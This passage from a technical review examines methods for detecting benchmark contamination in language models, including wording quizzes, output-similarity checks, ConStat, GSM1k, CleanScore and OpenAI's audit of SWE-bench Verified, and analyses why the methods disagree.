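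*DE-COP* (Duarte, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) asks a model to tell a real passage from a book apart from three paraphrases of it, and the results depend on which model wrote the paraphrases. Claude 2.1's results separated older, suspect books from books too new for its training data with an AUROC of 94.8% when Claude 2.0 had written the paraphrases, but 88.4% when ChatGPT had, although Claude 2.1's training was the same in both cases. Duarte and colleagues suggest that a model may be slightly better at recognising text it has generated itself, which would help it rule out the paraphrases. The same could happen in the Data Contamination Quiz when GPT-4 answers questions that GPT-4 reworded.

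Ten people who took the *DE-COP* quiz scored 34%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so the paraphrases were not obviously artificial. *DE-COP* also compares each suspect book with unseen books, which should cancel out a general preference for natural wording. But the unseen books are all recent, so the comparison has the same weakness as WikiMIA, the test set of old and new Wikipedia articles.

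Golchin and Surdeanu tested their quiz on text the models had not seen. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 1,000 items from each of two recent datasets, then quizzed them on 100 items at a time. When none of the 100 had been in the fine-tuning data, the models picked the original for at most 5% of them, so the rewording rarely revealed which version was the original. When all 100 had been in the data, the models picked the original for 70% to 87%. These controls did not include GPT-4.

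When half of the items had been in the data, the quiz gave estimates of 47% to 49%, partly because some of its errors cancelled out. In one of the four cases, GPT-3.5 recognised only 35 of the 50 exposed items, but it also picked the original for 13 of the 50 unexposed ones, which brought the total to 48. The quiz can therefore estimate the exposed fraction well while often being wrong about which items the model has seen.

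### Answers that are too much alike

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization or Memorization*, expect a model that has memorised an answer to keep giving nearly the same one. Their method, Contamination Detection via output Distribution (CDD), needs no reference answer. The auditor first has the model answer a question by always choosing the most probable token, then generates 50 more answers with some randomness. The edit distance between two answers is the number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. The method calculates

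peakedness = number of the 50 answers close to the first answer / 50

An answer counts as close if it is within an edit distance of 5% of the longest answer's length, with that length capped at 100 tokens. CDD labels the item contaminated if the peakedness is above 1%. One close answer out of 50 gives a peakedness of 2%, so one is enough.

In an experiment on models fine-tuned in various ways on HumanEval or GSM8K, CDD gave the right label in about 71% of cases. It also detected contamination from altered versions of the items alone, which the other methods mostly missed.

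CDD fails when a question leaves little room for different answers. If the ferry question asks for a number alone, a competent model will write "160" every time. Golchin and Surdeanu report that CDD wrongly flags nearly everything when the answers naturally vary so little. DVD, the method based on 50 answers in the previous section, uses almost the opposite idea, that a contaminated model's answers will vary more. (DVD measures variation in token probabilities, not in wording, so both ideas could be right in some cases.)

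Dong and colleagues also tried CDD on two versions of ChatGPT, using a stricter rule that flagged a problem only if more than 20% of the answers were identical to the first. They compared HumanEval with a version they altered and translated into other languages, and with 90 easy Codeforces problems published after the models' training data ended.

| | June 2023: flagged | June 2023: solved | November 2023: flagged | November 2023: solved |
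|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 23.8% | 61.3% | 41.5% | 72.5% |
| Altered HumanEval | 9.8% | 43.0% | 11.0% | 46.8% |
| New Codeforces problems | 0% | 6.2% | 0% | 7.9% |

Dong and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT was probably contaminated with HumanEval. The results fit that conclusion, but the share of flagged problems also rises and falls with the share of solved ones. A model may repeatedly give the same correct program for an easy problem but many different wrong programs for a hard one. Because the new problems were so hard for ChatGPT, they provide little evidence of how CDD would treat an easy problem that the model had not seen.

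### What recitation proves

Recitation is much stronger evidence when the passage is long and hard to predict. Suppose a model that has never seen the passage would give each of the next 25 tokens a probability of 0.5. Its chance of producing all of them is about one in 34 million. If the text is so predictable that each token has a probability of 0.9, the chance rises to about 7%.

Even a convincing recitation doesn't identify the document that the model learned from. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token passages that the models could complete verbatim when given the first half. They then deleted these passages from the training data and retrained the models from scratch. The new models could still complete up to about 40% of the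 deleted passages.

The researchers found near-copies still in the data for every such passage they looked up. When they also deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage, the models completed only about 1%, mostly predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. So a model that recites a hard-to-guess test item has almost certainly been trained on that content in some form, though not necessarily on the benchmark's own file.

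A search of the training text can also miss an item the model can recite. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on many damaged copies of a passage, for example with half of the tokens replaced at random. The models reconstructed the original wording, even though no copy contained a run of it long enough for an n-gram search to find.

A model's failure to recite an item is weak evidence that the item was not in its training data. When Golchin and Surdeanu fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 for three passes over the two recent datasets, guided completion recovered at most one of 100 exposed items, while the quiz detected 70 to 87. OpenAI had disclosed that GPT-4's training data included most of GSM8K's training split, but guided completion recovered only 2% of a sample from that split, while the quiz gave a contamination estimate of 79%.

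Golchin and Surdeanu found that the November 2023 version of GPT-4 often refused to complete dataset items, which they attribute to filters against reproducing copyrighted text. In one example, it would not complete an item that the June version had recited exactly.

A model can also benefit from a remembered solution without copying it, for instance by knowing which part of a program to change. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark built on public code, found that models' successful solutions shared little text with the reference solutions. It takes this as evidence against word-for-word memorisation, but acknowledges that contamination is still possible.

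### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit in which one model spent many turns trying to get others to recite test material. The company had become suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that it considered almost impossible. One of these came from Django, a popular tool for building websites. The hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned this setting and guessed that Django had added it around version 4.1 or 4.2. (It was version 4.1.)

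For each task in the benchmark, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 received the task's ID, description, reference fix and tests, and had 15 turns to draw out what the other model had memorised. It could change its approach after each reply and write the opening words of the next reply. A judge model rated how much new information about the task each reply contained, from "none" to "strong". For cases rated "strong", another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the examples that the company published.

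GPT-5.2 received a task ID and a hint that Django shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It named the right file and function and gave the condition the real fix added, including a check for a missing password that was not in the hint. OpenAI describes this as the exact reference fix, but GPT-5.2 put the new lines too early. In the real fix, they come after the code that checks whether the username was supplied under another field name, such as email. GPT-5.2's version would stop before that check and could reject valid logins.

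Claude Opus 4.5 received the ID and topic of a task from Astropy, a library for astronomers. It named the file and function, then quoted word for word a two-line comment and the four lines of code below it. But the fix was to delete those lines, which were already in Astropy's public code, so a model could have learned them without seeing the fix or the benchmark.

The Gemini example is the most convincing because GPT-5 gave Gemini only a task ID. Gemini produced a task title close to the real one ("trailing newlines" instead of "trailing newline in usernames") and the complete fix, with the correct file and line numbers. The fix changes the end of a text pattern in two places, which would be easy to guess from a description of the bug, but Gemini had no description.

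These examples support OpenAI's conclusion that all three models had seen at least some of the problems or solutions. But OpenAI gives no contamination rate for any of the models, so readers can't tell whether strong recall affected three tasks or 300. OpenAI also says it found evidence that models are more likely to solve tasks they have seen, but gives no solve rates for seen and unseen tasks.

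The same procedure found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark that OpenAI recommends instead. The cases were much rarer and less serious, and no model produced a complete reference fix word for word. This suggests that the questioning method doesn't produce convincing recitations from every coding benchmark.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), human experts revealed each task description to a model piece by piece, without showing it the code, and checked whether it produced correct details they had not yet revealed. Every model tested showed signs of recall in more than 65% of tasks. In more than 18%, the model recalled parts of the fix or details of the tests.

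The 18% figure is better evidence of memorisation, because the 65% includes cases where the model only named the right file, function or general approach. A good programmer can often work these out from a bug report. Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, found that models could name the faulty file from the report alone with up to 76% accuracy. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) gives 53% as the highest accuracy in the 2025 study for files from outside the benchmark. Models therefore seem to have an advantage on SWE-bench, but they can often identify the right file outside it too.

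### Recalling the repository or the benchmark

Django is public, and its later versions contain the fixes that SWE-bench Verified uses as reference answers. GPT-5.2 could have learned the login fix from any of those versions. Even Gemini's response to a bare task ID doesn't prove that it trained on the benchmark's file. The ID includes the original code change's number on GitHub, so Gemini could have learned there which change the number refers to.

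Where a model learned a fix makes little difference to its score, because it can use the fix either way. But the source matters for prevention, because deleting the benchmark's files from the training data would leave the same fixes in Django's code. A developer who wants a model to work well with Django is unlikely to remove that code. The source also affects what the score means for users. Familiarity with Django is useful to someone who works on Django but less useful to a company with its own private code, and memory of an old fix won't help either of them with a new bug.

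Chen and colleagues tried to measure how much this familiarity contributes to scores. They disguised each code repository by renaming its files and functions, reordering parts of the code and rewriting some of the code near the bug, all without changing what the program does. They also reworded the task description. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved with no change, with only the description reworded, with only the names changed, and with all the changes combined.

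| Model | No change | Reworded description | New names | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 44.6 | 37.2 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 46.8 | 40.4 | 35.6 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8 | 70.8 | 66.8 | 66.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 tasks) | 56.7 | | | 42.3 |

Rewording the description had little effect, so the models don't seem to depend on its exact wording. They may still have recognised the bug and remembered the fix. Renaming had a larger effect, but it interferes with two kinds of memory at once, because it makes the repository unfamiliar and prevents the model from copying a remembered fix directly. The largest fall was for Gemini, which the researchers tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall.

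New names could also make code harder to understand for a model that has never seen it. In one of the researchers' examples, "QuerySet", which describes a set of database queries, becomes "LedgerSuite". To check for this, they ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks created after its release. It solved 17.3% with or without the disguise, which suggests the changes don't make tasks harder in themselves. But the sample is small and the score is low, so a drop in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five tasks, which chance could hide.

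New repositories can also contain code that a model saw in training. *BenchChecker* (2026) tested three models on 580 repositories created after the models' reported training cutoffs. At a p-value below 0.05, it found signs of memorisation in 68 to 82 of them, depending on the model, where chance alone would produce about 29. It attributes this to new projects often reusing older code and documentation.

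## Comparing scores on old and new questions

Signs that a model remembers a test are a poor guide to how much its score is inflated. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) therefore defines contamination by its effect, counting a model as contaminated if it scores higher on a public test than its results on comparable questions predict. An auditor can check this with scores alone, whereas calculating the estimated performance gain also requires searching the training text.

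### Predicting the public score

ConStat is a statistical test built on this definition. The auditor first chooses the comparable questions, which can be of three kinds.

| Reference questions | Source for GSM8K | What an unexpectedly low score on them suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded items | GPT-4 Turbo rewrites each question | The model depends on the exact wording |
| New items in the same style | GPT-4 Turbo writes about 1,000 questions | The model depends on the particular questions |
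| Another test of the same skill | MathQA, a multiple-choice maths test | The model does well only on this benchmark |

The reference questions may be harder or easier than the public ones, so a plain difference in scores would be misleading. ConStat corrects for this with a group of reference models. Dekoninck and colleagues used 20 models from well-known developers, plus an imaginary one that guesses at random. The auditor scores them all on both tests and sorts the two lists of scores. The lowest score on one test is paired with the lowest on the other, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on. A smooth curve through these pairs converts any score on the reference questions into an expected score on the public test. Then

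estimated inflation = score on the public test − score expected from the reference questions

In the researchers' example, a model solves 60% of the reference questions. The curve converts this to an expected 37% on the public test, which is evidently harder. The model scores 72% on that test, so the estimated inflation is 35 percentage points.

The auditor estimates the margin of error by repeating the calculation many times, each time with a new random sample of the reference models and the questions. This gives a p-value and a lower bound for the inflation. Mistral 7B, for example, solved 39.0% of GSM8K, about 8.3 points more than expected from its results on new questions, with a 95% lower bound of 4.5 points. None of the reference models did significantly worse than expected on reworded questions.

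Dekoninck and colleagues tested ConStat on 61 models they had deliberately contaminated. With new questions as the reference, it detected 60 of them. With reworded questions, it detected 41 of the 46 that had trained on the original wording. Its estimates of inflation also closely matched the true inflation (r² = 0.94), which they measured as the difference between scores on the half of the benchmark used in training and the half held back. But that difference leaves out any gain that spreads to both halves, as it did with Spiesberger and colleagues' murder mysteries, so the close match doesn't show that ConStat can detect such a gain.

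The result also depends on the reference models. If exposure had raised all their public scores by five points, the curve would predict scores five points too high, and another model with the same gain would appear uncontaminated. Dekoninck and colleagues point out that relative scores are enough for choosing between models. However, relative scores don't show how many problems a model can really solve.

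Checking a benchmark score against a different benchmark is riskier than checking it against new questions in the same style. When researchers compared Phi-2's GSM8K score of 58.9% with its score on MathQA, the GSM8K score looked inflated by 39 points. They suspect the gap reflects a difference in format, because models can write out their reasoning on GSM8K but had to answer immediately on the researchers' MathQA test.

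Scores can also be inflated when the training data contains no test questions. The three leading 7-billion-parameter models on a public leaderboard scored about 7 points too high on GSM8K. Dekoninck and colleagues suggest that selection could explain this, because the leaderboard listed thousands of models and developers often choose between versions of a model by their benchmark scores. Under ConStat's definition, such inflation counts as contamination, but searching the training text would not reveal it.

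### A second GSM8K

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, the best-known set of new questions, which was written to match GSM8K. Human annotators saw three GSM8K problems and, without help from a language model, wrote new ones that took the same number of steps. Other annotators then solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded problems where the two answers differed. The team also dropped problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K. Of the 2,108 drafts, 1,205 remained.

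The researchers checked in two ways whether the new problems matched GSM8K. They showed people four GSM8K problems and one new one, and paid them for spotting the new one. People picked correctly 21.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. In a 15-minute contest, others solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new problems were no harder and perhaps slightly easier.

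The worst models scored about 8 points lower on the new problems. Nearly every version of Microsoft's Phi and most of the Mistral models had a gap, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models of the time had little or none. A small gap for a single model is weak evidence, because the difference has a standard error of about 1.8 points for a model that solves 70% of both sets. A gap of 8 points, or one that recurs across a whole family, is hard to attribute to chance.

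The leading models may show no gap because their developers filtered the training data more carefully, or because the models could solve such problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. A model that would solve 95% of the problems anyway can gain at most five points from seeing them, so a strong model could have trained on all of GSM8K and still show almost no inflation.

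Zhang and colleagues also compared each model's gap with the probability it assigned to the GSM8K test questions. The two were only loosely related, with a rank correlation of 0.36. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K problems in their training data and assigned the test questions high probabilities, yet they had almost no gap. The Math-Shepherd model had one of the largest gaps but assigned the questions fairly low probabilities. The researchers suspect it learned about correct solutions indirectly, from the model that graded its steps during training.

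### CleanScore

*CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) examines more closely what a gap of a given size could mean. It compares each public question with two rewrites that keep its numbers, facts and answer. For each question, it takes the model's result on the original (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and subtracts the model's average result on the rewrites. The mean of these differences over all questions is the public-form advantage.

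A higher score on the original questions doesn't prove exposure, because rewriting can make a question harder. Opoku and Banahene cite a reanalysis in which uncontaminated models did about 21 points worse on reworded HellaSwag items. They wrote a control bank of 60 maths and 40 science questions that had never been public, then rewrote those under the same rules. No model can have seen the originals in this bank, so any gap there must come from the rewriting or chance.

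Rewriting might affect the benchmark and the control bank differently, so they also allow for a mismatch, ρ, of two points in their main analysis. The effect of exposure then lies between

lowest plausible advantage − highest plausible control gap − ρ

and

highest plausible advantage − lowest plausible control gap + ρ

SmolLM2 1.7B, for example, solved 47.5% of the GSM8K originals and 43.0% of the rewrites. Its advantage was 4.5 ± 6.6 points, and its control gap was 0 ± 13.6 points. The effect of exposure could therefore be from −17.7 points (4.5 − 6.6 − 13.6 − 2) to +26.7 points (4.5 + 6.6 + 13.6 + 2). This range is wide mostly because the control bank is small.

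Opoku and Banahene registered the audit's models, questions and rule for claiming contamination before they queried any model. The rule required both the advantage and the effect of exposure to be clearly different from zero. They tested five open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on 200 questions from GSM8K and 200 from ARC-Challenge, a science test. The ten advantages ranged from −2.5 to +4.5 points, and none met the rule.

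The first run cut off answers after 320 tokens, which affected 30% of Qwen2.5 7B's maths answers. In a rerun with a longer limit, its score rose from 71.0% to 93.0%. The conclusions stayed the same in that rerun and in another that changed how the models answered the ARC questions.

The rule was also so strict that, in simulations with a real advantage of ten points, it detected contamination in only 5% of GSM8K audits and 11% of ARC audits. The interval around the advantage would by itself have excluded zero in at least 96% of audits, but it can't separate the effect of exposure from the effect of rewriting. The researchers have designed a larger audit, with 800 GSM8K questions and 900 controls, but have not yet run it.

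### What rewritten questions miss

The more important result came from four models that Opoku and Banahene deliberately contaminated by fine-tuning them on 1,000 examples that included the original wording of 100 of the GSM8K questions. They repeated the training with four random seeds. The table shows how many more points each model gained on those 100 questions than on the 100 that were not in the fine-tuning data.

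| Model | Gain on the original wording | Gain on unseen rewrites | Visible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 46.0 | 36.1 | 9.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 24.3 | 15.4 | 8.9 |
| StableLM 2 1.6B | 18.0 | 21.3 | −3.3 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 12.5 | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| Average | 25.2 | 19.2 | 6.0 |

Comparing originals with rewrites shows only the last column. On average, 76% of the gain (95% interval 50% to 113%) carried over to the rewrites, so the comparison would miss it. For StableLM, the comparison would have shown a small difference in the wrong direction.

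On ARC, the audit's rewrites changed the question but kept the four answer options. After training on questions with the text of their correct answers, StableLM gained 49 points on the originals and 51 on the rewrites. A model that has memorised the right option can pick it out under either version of the question. When the researchers reworded the options too, the gain fell to about 20 points.

These models were small and their contamination was concentrated, so the 76% shouldn't be applied to commercial models. OLMo's figures also partly reflect forgetting. In one run, fine-tuning lowered its score on unseen questions by 34 points, and much of its "gain" on the questions it had seen came from avoiding that loss. But ConStat's experiments show a similar pattern. Among the fine-tuned GSM8K models that it detected with reworded questions, the estimated inflation was on average 2.28 times as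 large when Dekoninck and colleagues used new questions instead.

Comparing scores on old and new questions does not detect any gain from contamination that also raises scores on new questions in the same style. Testing the model on a different benchmark could reveal that gain, but the two benchmarks will also differ in format and difficulty, which affect scores too.

### From SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro

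People often make this comparison with coding benchmarks. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*, which introduces the company's newer benchmark, reports that most top models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified, but the best two on Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored only 23.3% and 23.1%. The website Theory Delta calls this gap of more than 47 points "the contamination signal", though it concedes that Pro's harder tasks could explain part of it.

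Scale AI made Pro harder on purpose. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) count 161 tasks among Verified's 500 that need a change of only one or two lines. They excluded such small edits from Pro, where the average reference solution changes 107 lines across four files. Verified also uses only Python projects, while Pro includes other languages. A model that had never seen either benchmark would probably do much worse on Pro.

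The size of the gap also depends on how evaluators run the test. Deng and colleagues give GPT-5 a score of 41.8% at its high reasoning setting, on the same public tasks where Scale AI had reported 23.3%. The higher score narrows the gap, and so the supposed evidence of contamination, by 18.5 points, although what had leaked did not change.

Faulty tasks also distort the comparison. OpenAI's audit of Verified covered 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of Pro's public tasks are broken. Many of these have tests that reject correct solutions, which lowers the score for reasons unrelated to leakage. OpenAI has since withdrawn its recommendation of Pro.

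By June 2026, the gap had become much smaller. R&D World (2026), reproducing figures from Anthropic's system cards, reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% on Verified and 80.0% on Pro, and that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% and 69.2%. If the gap measured leakage, leakage of Verified would have fallen by more than half while its tasks and fixes were spreading further across the web. The gap more plausibly shrank because models improved, although Verified scores also had little room left to rise.

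Pro's tasks may have leaked as well. OpenAI had already found a few cases in Pro when it tried to make models recall SWE-bench fixes. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites footnotes in which OpenAI and Anthropic mention signs of memorisation on Pro. The top score is suspicious too. A model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score about 70%, so at least 10 of the 80.3 points that OpenAI reports for the best model must come from broken tasks. Some of these have tests too weak to catch a wrong solution. A model could pass others by guessing or remembering a requirement that the description leaves out.

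Even so, the models' lower scores on Chen and colleagues' disguised version of Verified suggest that Verified is contaminated. Pro allows a better comparison because Scale AI has kept 858 tasks private to check for overfitting. These tasks resemble the public ones but come from different projects. If a model did much worse on them than other models with similar public scores, it would be reasonable to suspect contamination.

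### Do private benchmarks last longer?

If leaked questions were the main reason that scores on public benchmarks climb until the best models are level, private benchmarks should stay useful for longer. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tested this on 60 benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models are too close together to tell apart reliably, and measure this with an index based on the scores of the top five:

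R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

saturation = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the five models' scores are level and approaches 0 as the scores spread out. It was at least 0.7, which the researchers count as high, for 29 of the 60 benchmarks. They found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks. Saturation tended to be higher in older benchmarks and lower in those with more questions.

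But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four are saturated, the saturation rate is 50% with a standard error of 25 percentage points, so the comparison could miss even a large benefit from privacy.

The index also exaggerates how close the models are, because it calculates the standard error as if a test of n questions had only √n. Suppose the best model scores 92% on a test of 1,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 88%. The ordinary standard error of the difference is 1.3 points, so the two are clearly distinguishable. The index uses a standard error of 7.5 points, which gives a saturation of 0.75. When Akhtar and colleagues used the actual number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, out of five, although the ranking changed little.

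Saturation is also only loosely connected with contamination. Five models can score about the same, whether that score is 40% or 95%. A leak that helped one model more than the others would spread the scores out and make the benchmark look less saturated. The researchers suggest that repeated tuning towards a fixed test could bring scores closer together without any leak, but they can't identify the cause from their data.

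The study gives a reason not to treat high or flat scores as evidence of leaked questions, since private benchmarks can saturate too. But it can't show how much contamination has raised scores on public benchmarks.

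## Why the methods give different answers

Samuel and colleagues ran five detection methods on the same models and benchmarks and found almost no agreement. They concluded that the methods cannot all be right, but did not find out why the results differed. Some of the disagreement comes from errors, but two methods can also disagree because they measure different things, in which case both may be right.

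### Five methods side by side

The study covered GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet, and the 70-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. At the time, developers used six of the eight benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K, DROP and HumanEval, to compare leading models. The other two were older collections of news stories (AG News) and film reviews (IMDB).

Two of the methods, Min-K% Prob and the order test, need token probabilities, while two others, Golchin and Surdeanu's completion test and wording quiz, need only the model's written answers. Samuel and colleagues added their own quiz, in which the model sees an item and chooses which of four others comes next in the benchmark's file. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

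The table shows some of the results for test items. "Completions" is the number of items, out of ten, for which the model's ending matched or nearly matched the real one.

| Benchmark | Model | Wording quiz | Order quiz | Completions | Order test (p-value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | GPT-4 | 83% | 36% | 0 | |
| HumanEval | Claude 3 | 90% | 24% | 0 | |
| HumanEval | Llama 3 | 85% | 31% | 0 | 0.59 |
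| DROP | GPT-4 | 57% | 21% | 0 | |
| DROP | Claude 3 | 53% | 25% | 0 | |
| DROP | Llama 3 | 38% | 32% | 0 | 0.85 |
| IMDB | GPT-4 | 76% | 83% | 0 | |
| IMDB | Claude 3 | 60% | 65% | 0 | |
| IMDB | Llama 3 | 41% | 86% | 0 | 0.21 |

Someone with only the wording quiz results would think that all three models knew most of HumanEval, while someone with only the completions would think that none of them had seen it. The order quiz points to IMDB instead, but if the file lists several reviews of the same film in a row, a model could find the next review by matching the film, without having seen the dataset. The researchers regard the order quiz as good evidence mainly when nothing in the content reveals the order. They also suspect that the wording quiz produces high figures partly because models can spot an unnatural rewording.

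The study measured agreement with the rank correlation between each pair of methods. The correlation is 1 if two methods put all the results in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The largest of the ten correlations was only 0.32, between Min-K% Prob and the wording quiz.

Even the positive correlation between the wording quiz and Min-K% Prob is a sign of disagreement. The study reports Min-K% Prob as positive numbers, such as 7.42 for Llama 3 on HumanEval. The logarithm of a probability can never be above zero, so the researchers must have dropped the minus sign, and a higher reported value means less probable text. The correlation therefore means that the wording quiz tended to show stronger signs of contamination where Min-K% Prob showed weaker ones.

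The correlations are weak evidence in any case, because each is based on at most 57 results, or at most 31 if either method needs token probabilities, which GPT-4 and Claude 3 do not provide. With 31 results, two unrelated methods would show a correlation of at least 0.32, positive or negative, about 8% of the time, so the largest of ten such correlations could easily be that big by chance.

Some of the correlations also compare p-values with percentages, which Samuel and colleagues acknowledge is a slight liberty. A p-value doesn't measure how much of a benchmark the model has seen. If a benchmark is clean, a valid test is as likely to give a p-value of 0.9 as one of 0.2, so two valid tests would rank a set of clean benchmarks in unrelated orders. We should therefore expect low correlations if most of these benchmarks were clean, or if the models had seen too little of them for the tests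 to detect.

The completion test also produces a p-value for whether naming the benchmark improves the completions. Of the 39 p-values for GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, three were below 0.05, and chance alone would produce about two. Each test used only ten items, so it was unlikely to detect a subtle effect.

### A model with known exposure

Samuel and colleagues also tested the methods on a model they had contaminated on purpose, so they knew which results were correct. They fine-tuned Llama 2 for three passes on known shares of the six newer benchmarks. They kept the questions but replaced the reference answers with step-by-step solutions written by Llama 2, as often happens in real fine-tuning data. They put four neighbouring items into each training example, which preserved some of the published order.

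The paper reports that no method's results tracked the model's known exposure to the data. The table shows three of the methods, with the splits ordered by how much of each the model had trained on.

| Split | Share trained on | Wording quiz, before and after | Order test p-value, before and after | Fall in printed Min-K% value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU test | 100% | 29%, 33% | 0.99, 0.81 | 1.94 |
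| Big Bench Hard | 100% | 33%, 38% | 0.00, 0.10 | 3.93 |
| ARC-Challenge training | 50% | 27%, 29% | 0.15, 0.33 | 1.78 |
| DROP training | 50% | 29%, 29% | 0.07, 0.01 | 1.76 |
| HumanEval | 25% | 75%, 76% | 0.07, 0.36 | 1.72 |
| GSM8K training | 25% | 60%, 37% | 0.61, 0.28 | 1.75 |
| ARC-Challenge test | 0% | 25%, 31% | 0.80, 0.57 | 1.73 |
| GSM8K test | 0% | 62%, 57% | 0.41, 0.07 | 1.65 |
| DROP test | 0% | 38%, 33% | 0.16, 0.30 | 1.43 |

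Some of the results went the wrong way. The order test flagged Big Bench Hard before the model had trained on it and gave a weaker result afterwards. On HumanEval, the original Llama 2 completed four of ten items almost exactly, which is enough to count as contaminated. After fine-tuning on a quarter of the benchmark, it completed none. (Llama 2 may already have seen some of these benchmarks in pre-training, so the "before" figures don't come from a model known to be clean.)

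Every Min-K% value fell after fine-tuning. Once the missing minus sign is restored, this means that the hardest tokens became more probable, as one would expect after training on the questions. The researchers were surprised because they took the fall to mean that the text had become less probable.

On this reading, Min-K% Prob followed exposure to some extent. The value fell by 1.43 to 1.73 on the splits the model had not trained on, by 1.72 to 1.78 on those it had partly trained on, and by 1.94 and 3.93 on the two it had trained on in full. In the three benchmarks with both exposed and unexposed splits, the value always fell further on the exposed split, although by as little as 0.05 for ARC-Challenge. Each value is an average over 100 items with a standard error of roughly 0.1 to 0.3, so the smallest of these differences could be noise.

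An auditor still could not have used the fall to detect exposure. Most of it also appeared on splits the model had not been exposed to, presumably because the model had become used to the format and style of benchmark questions. And an outside auditor usually would not have a copy of the model from before the exposure to compare it with.

The researchers also used weaker versions of some methods. Their order test split 100 items into ten blocks, whereas Oren and colleagues typically used 50 blocks, and most of their planted test sets had about 1,000 items. The researchers' test also joined each question to its original answer rather than the one the model had trained on.

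### Problems that models met in pre-training

Deliberate fine-tuning may be a poor imitation of the contamination that happens when a web crawler picks up a page of exam questions. *Identifying Data Contamination in LLMs for Mathematical Benchmarks*, a thesis by Mathis (2025), tested detectors on unplanned exposure. It introduces MathCONTA, a set of 100 mathematics problems with worked solutions. Half of them appear word for word in OpenWebMath, a public collection of mathematical web pages, and the other half do not. The four models tested, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, had all trained on OpenWebMath.

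The two halves had to differ only in exposure. Mathis matched them by type and difficulty, from simple word problems to competition problems, and copied formatting quirks from the web pages into the unseen problems. Mathis took the unseen problems from German textbooks that were not online and from competitions and forum posts after 2024, or wrote them.

Mathis tuned each method on 70 of the problems and tested it on the other 30. Across all four models combined, Min-K% Prob did best and was right in 56% of cases (95% interval 48% to 64%). The method that looks for overly similar answers was right in 48%, compared with about 71% in the original experiments on fine-tuned models. For two of the four models, it labeled every problem the same way. A majority vote of the methods did not help, and was right in 40% to 57% of cases depending on the model.

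These results suggest that detectors may disagree about single items simply because they do little better than chance. If two such detectors each flag half of the problems, they will disagree on about half of them, whatever the model has seen. But the study can't rule out that a detector is moderately useful, because with 30 problems, a detector needs to get at least 21 right (70%) to beat chance at the usual 5% significance level.

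Mathis also found that the four models solved, on average, 28% of the seen problems and 20% of the unseen ones. Each model's gap was between 6 and 12 points, and none was statistically significant. Mathis concludes that this kind of contamination has a limited effect on scores. But eight points would be a large difference on a leaderboard, and the study was too small to distinguish it from zero. Reliably detecting a gap between 28% and 20% in one model would require about 440 problems in each group instead of 50.

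### Can all the methods be right?

The methods' different answers contradict each other only if the methods measure the same quantity. Samuel and colleagues rely on that assumption when they argue that the methods "cannot all be simultaneously correct" because their answers differ.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and a model would solve 60% of them if it had never seen any. Its training text contains 100 of the questions word for word without their answers, and paraphrases of 50 others with their answers. The model can recite ten of the 100. Seeing a question without its answer doesn't help the model, but seeing the paraphrases with answers lets it solve all 50 of those questions instead of 30.

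Four investigators each use a perfect method:

Exact search of the training text: 100 / 1,000 = 10%

Search by meaning: (100 + 50) / 1,000 = 15%

Recitation: 10 / 1,000 = 1%

Score on the benchmark minus score on new questions: 62% − 60% = 2 points

All four are right, and so is the 5% that someone would get by counting only questions that appeared with their answers. Even two score comparisons could differ, because the gap might be smaller with reworded questions than with new ones.

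Methods that make no errors can also rank models differently. Suppose a second model has seen 300 of the questions word for word without answers, has seen no paraphrases, and can recite 40 of them.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Exact search | 10% | 30% |
| Search by meaning | 15% | 30% |
| Recitation | 1% | 4% |
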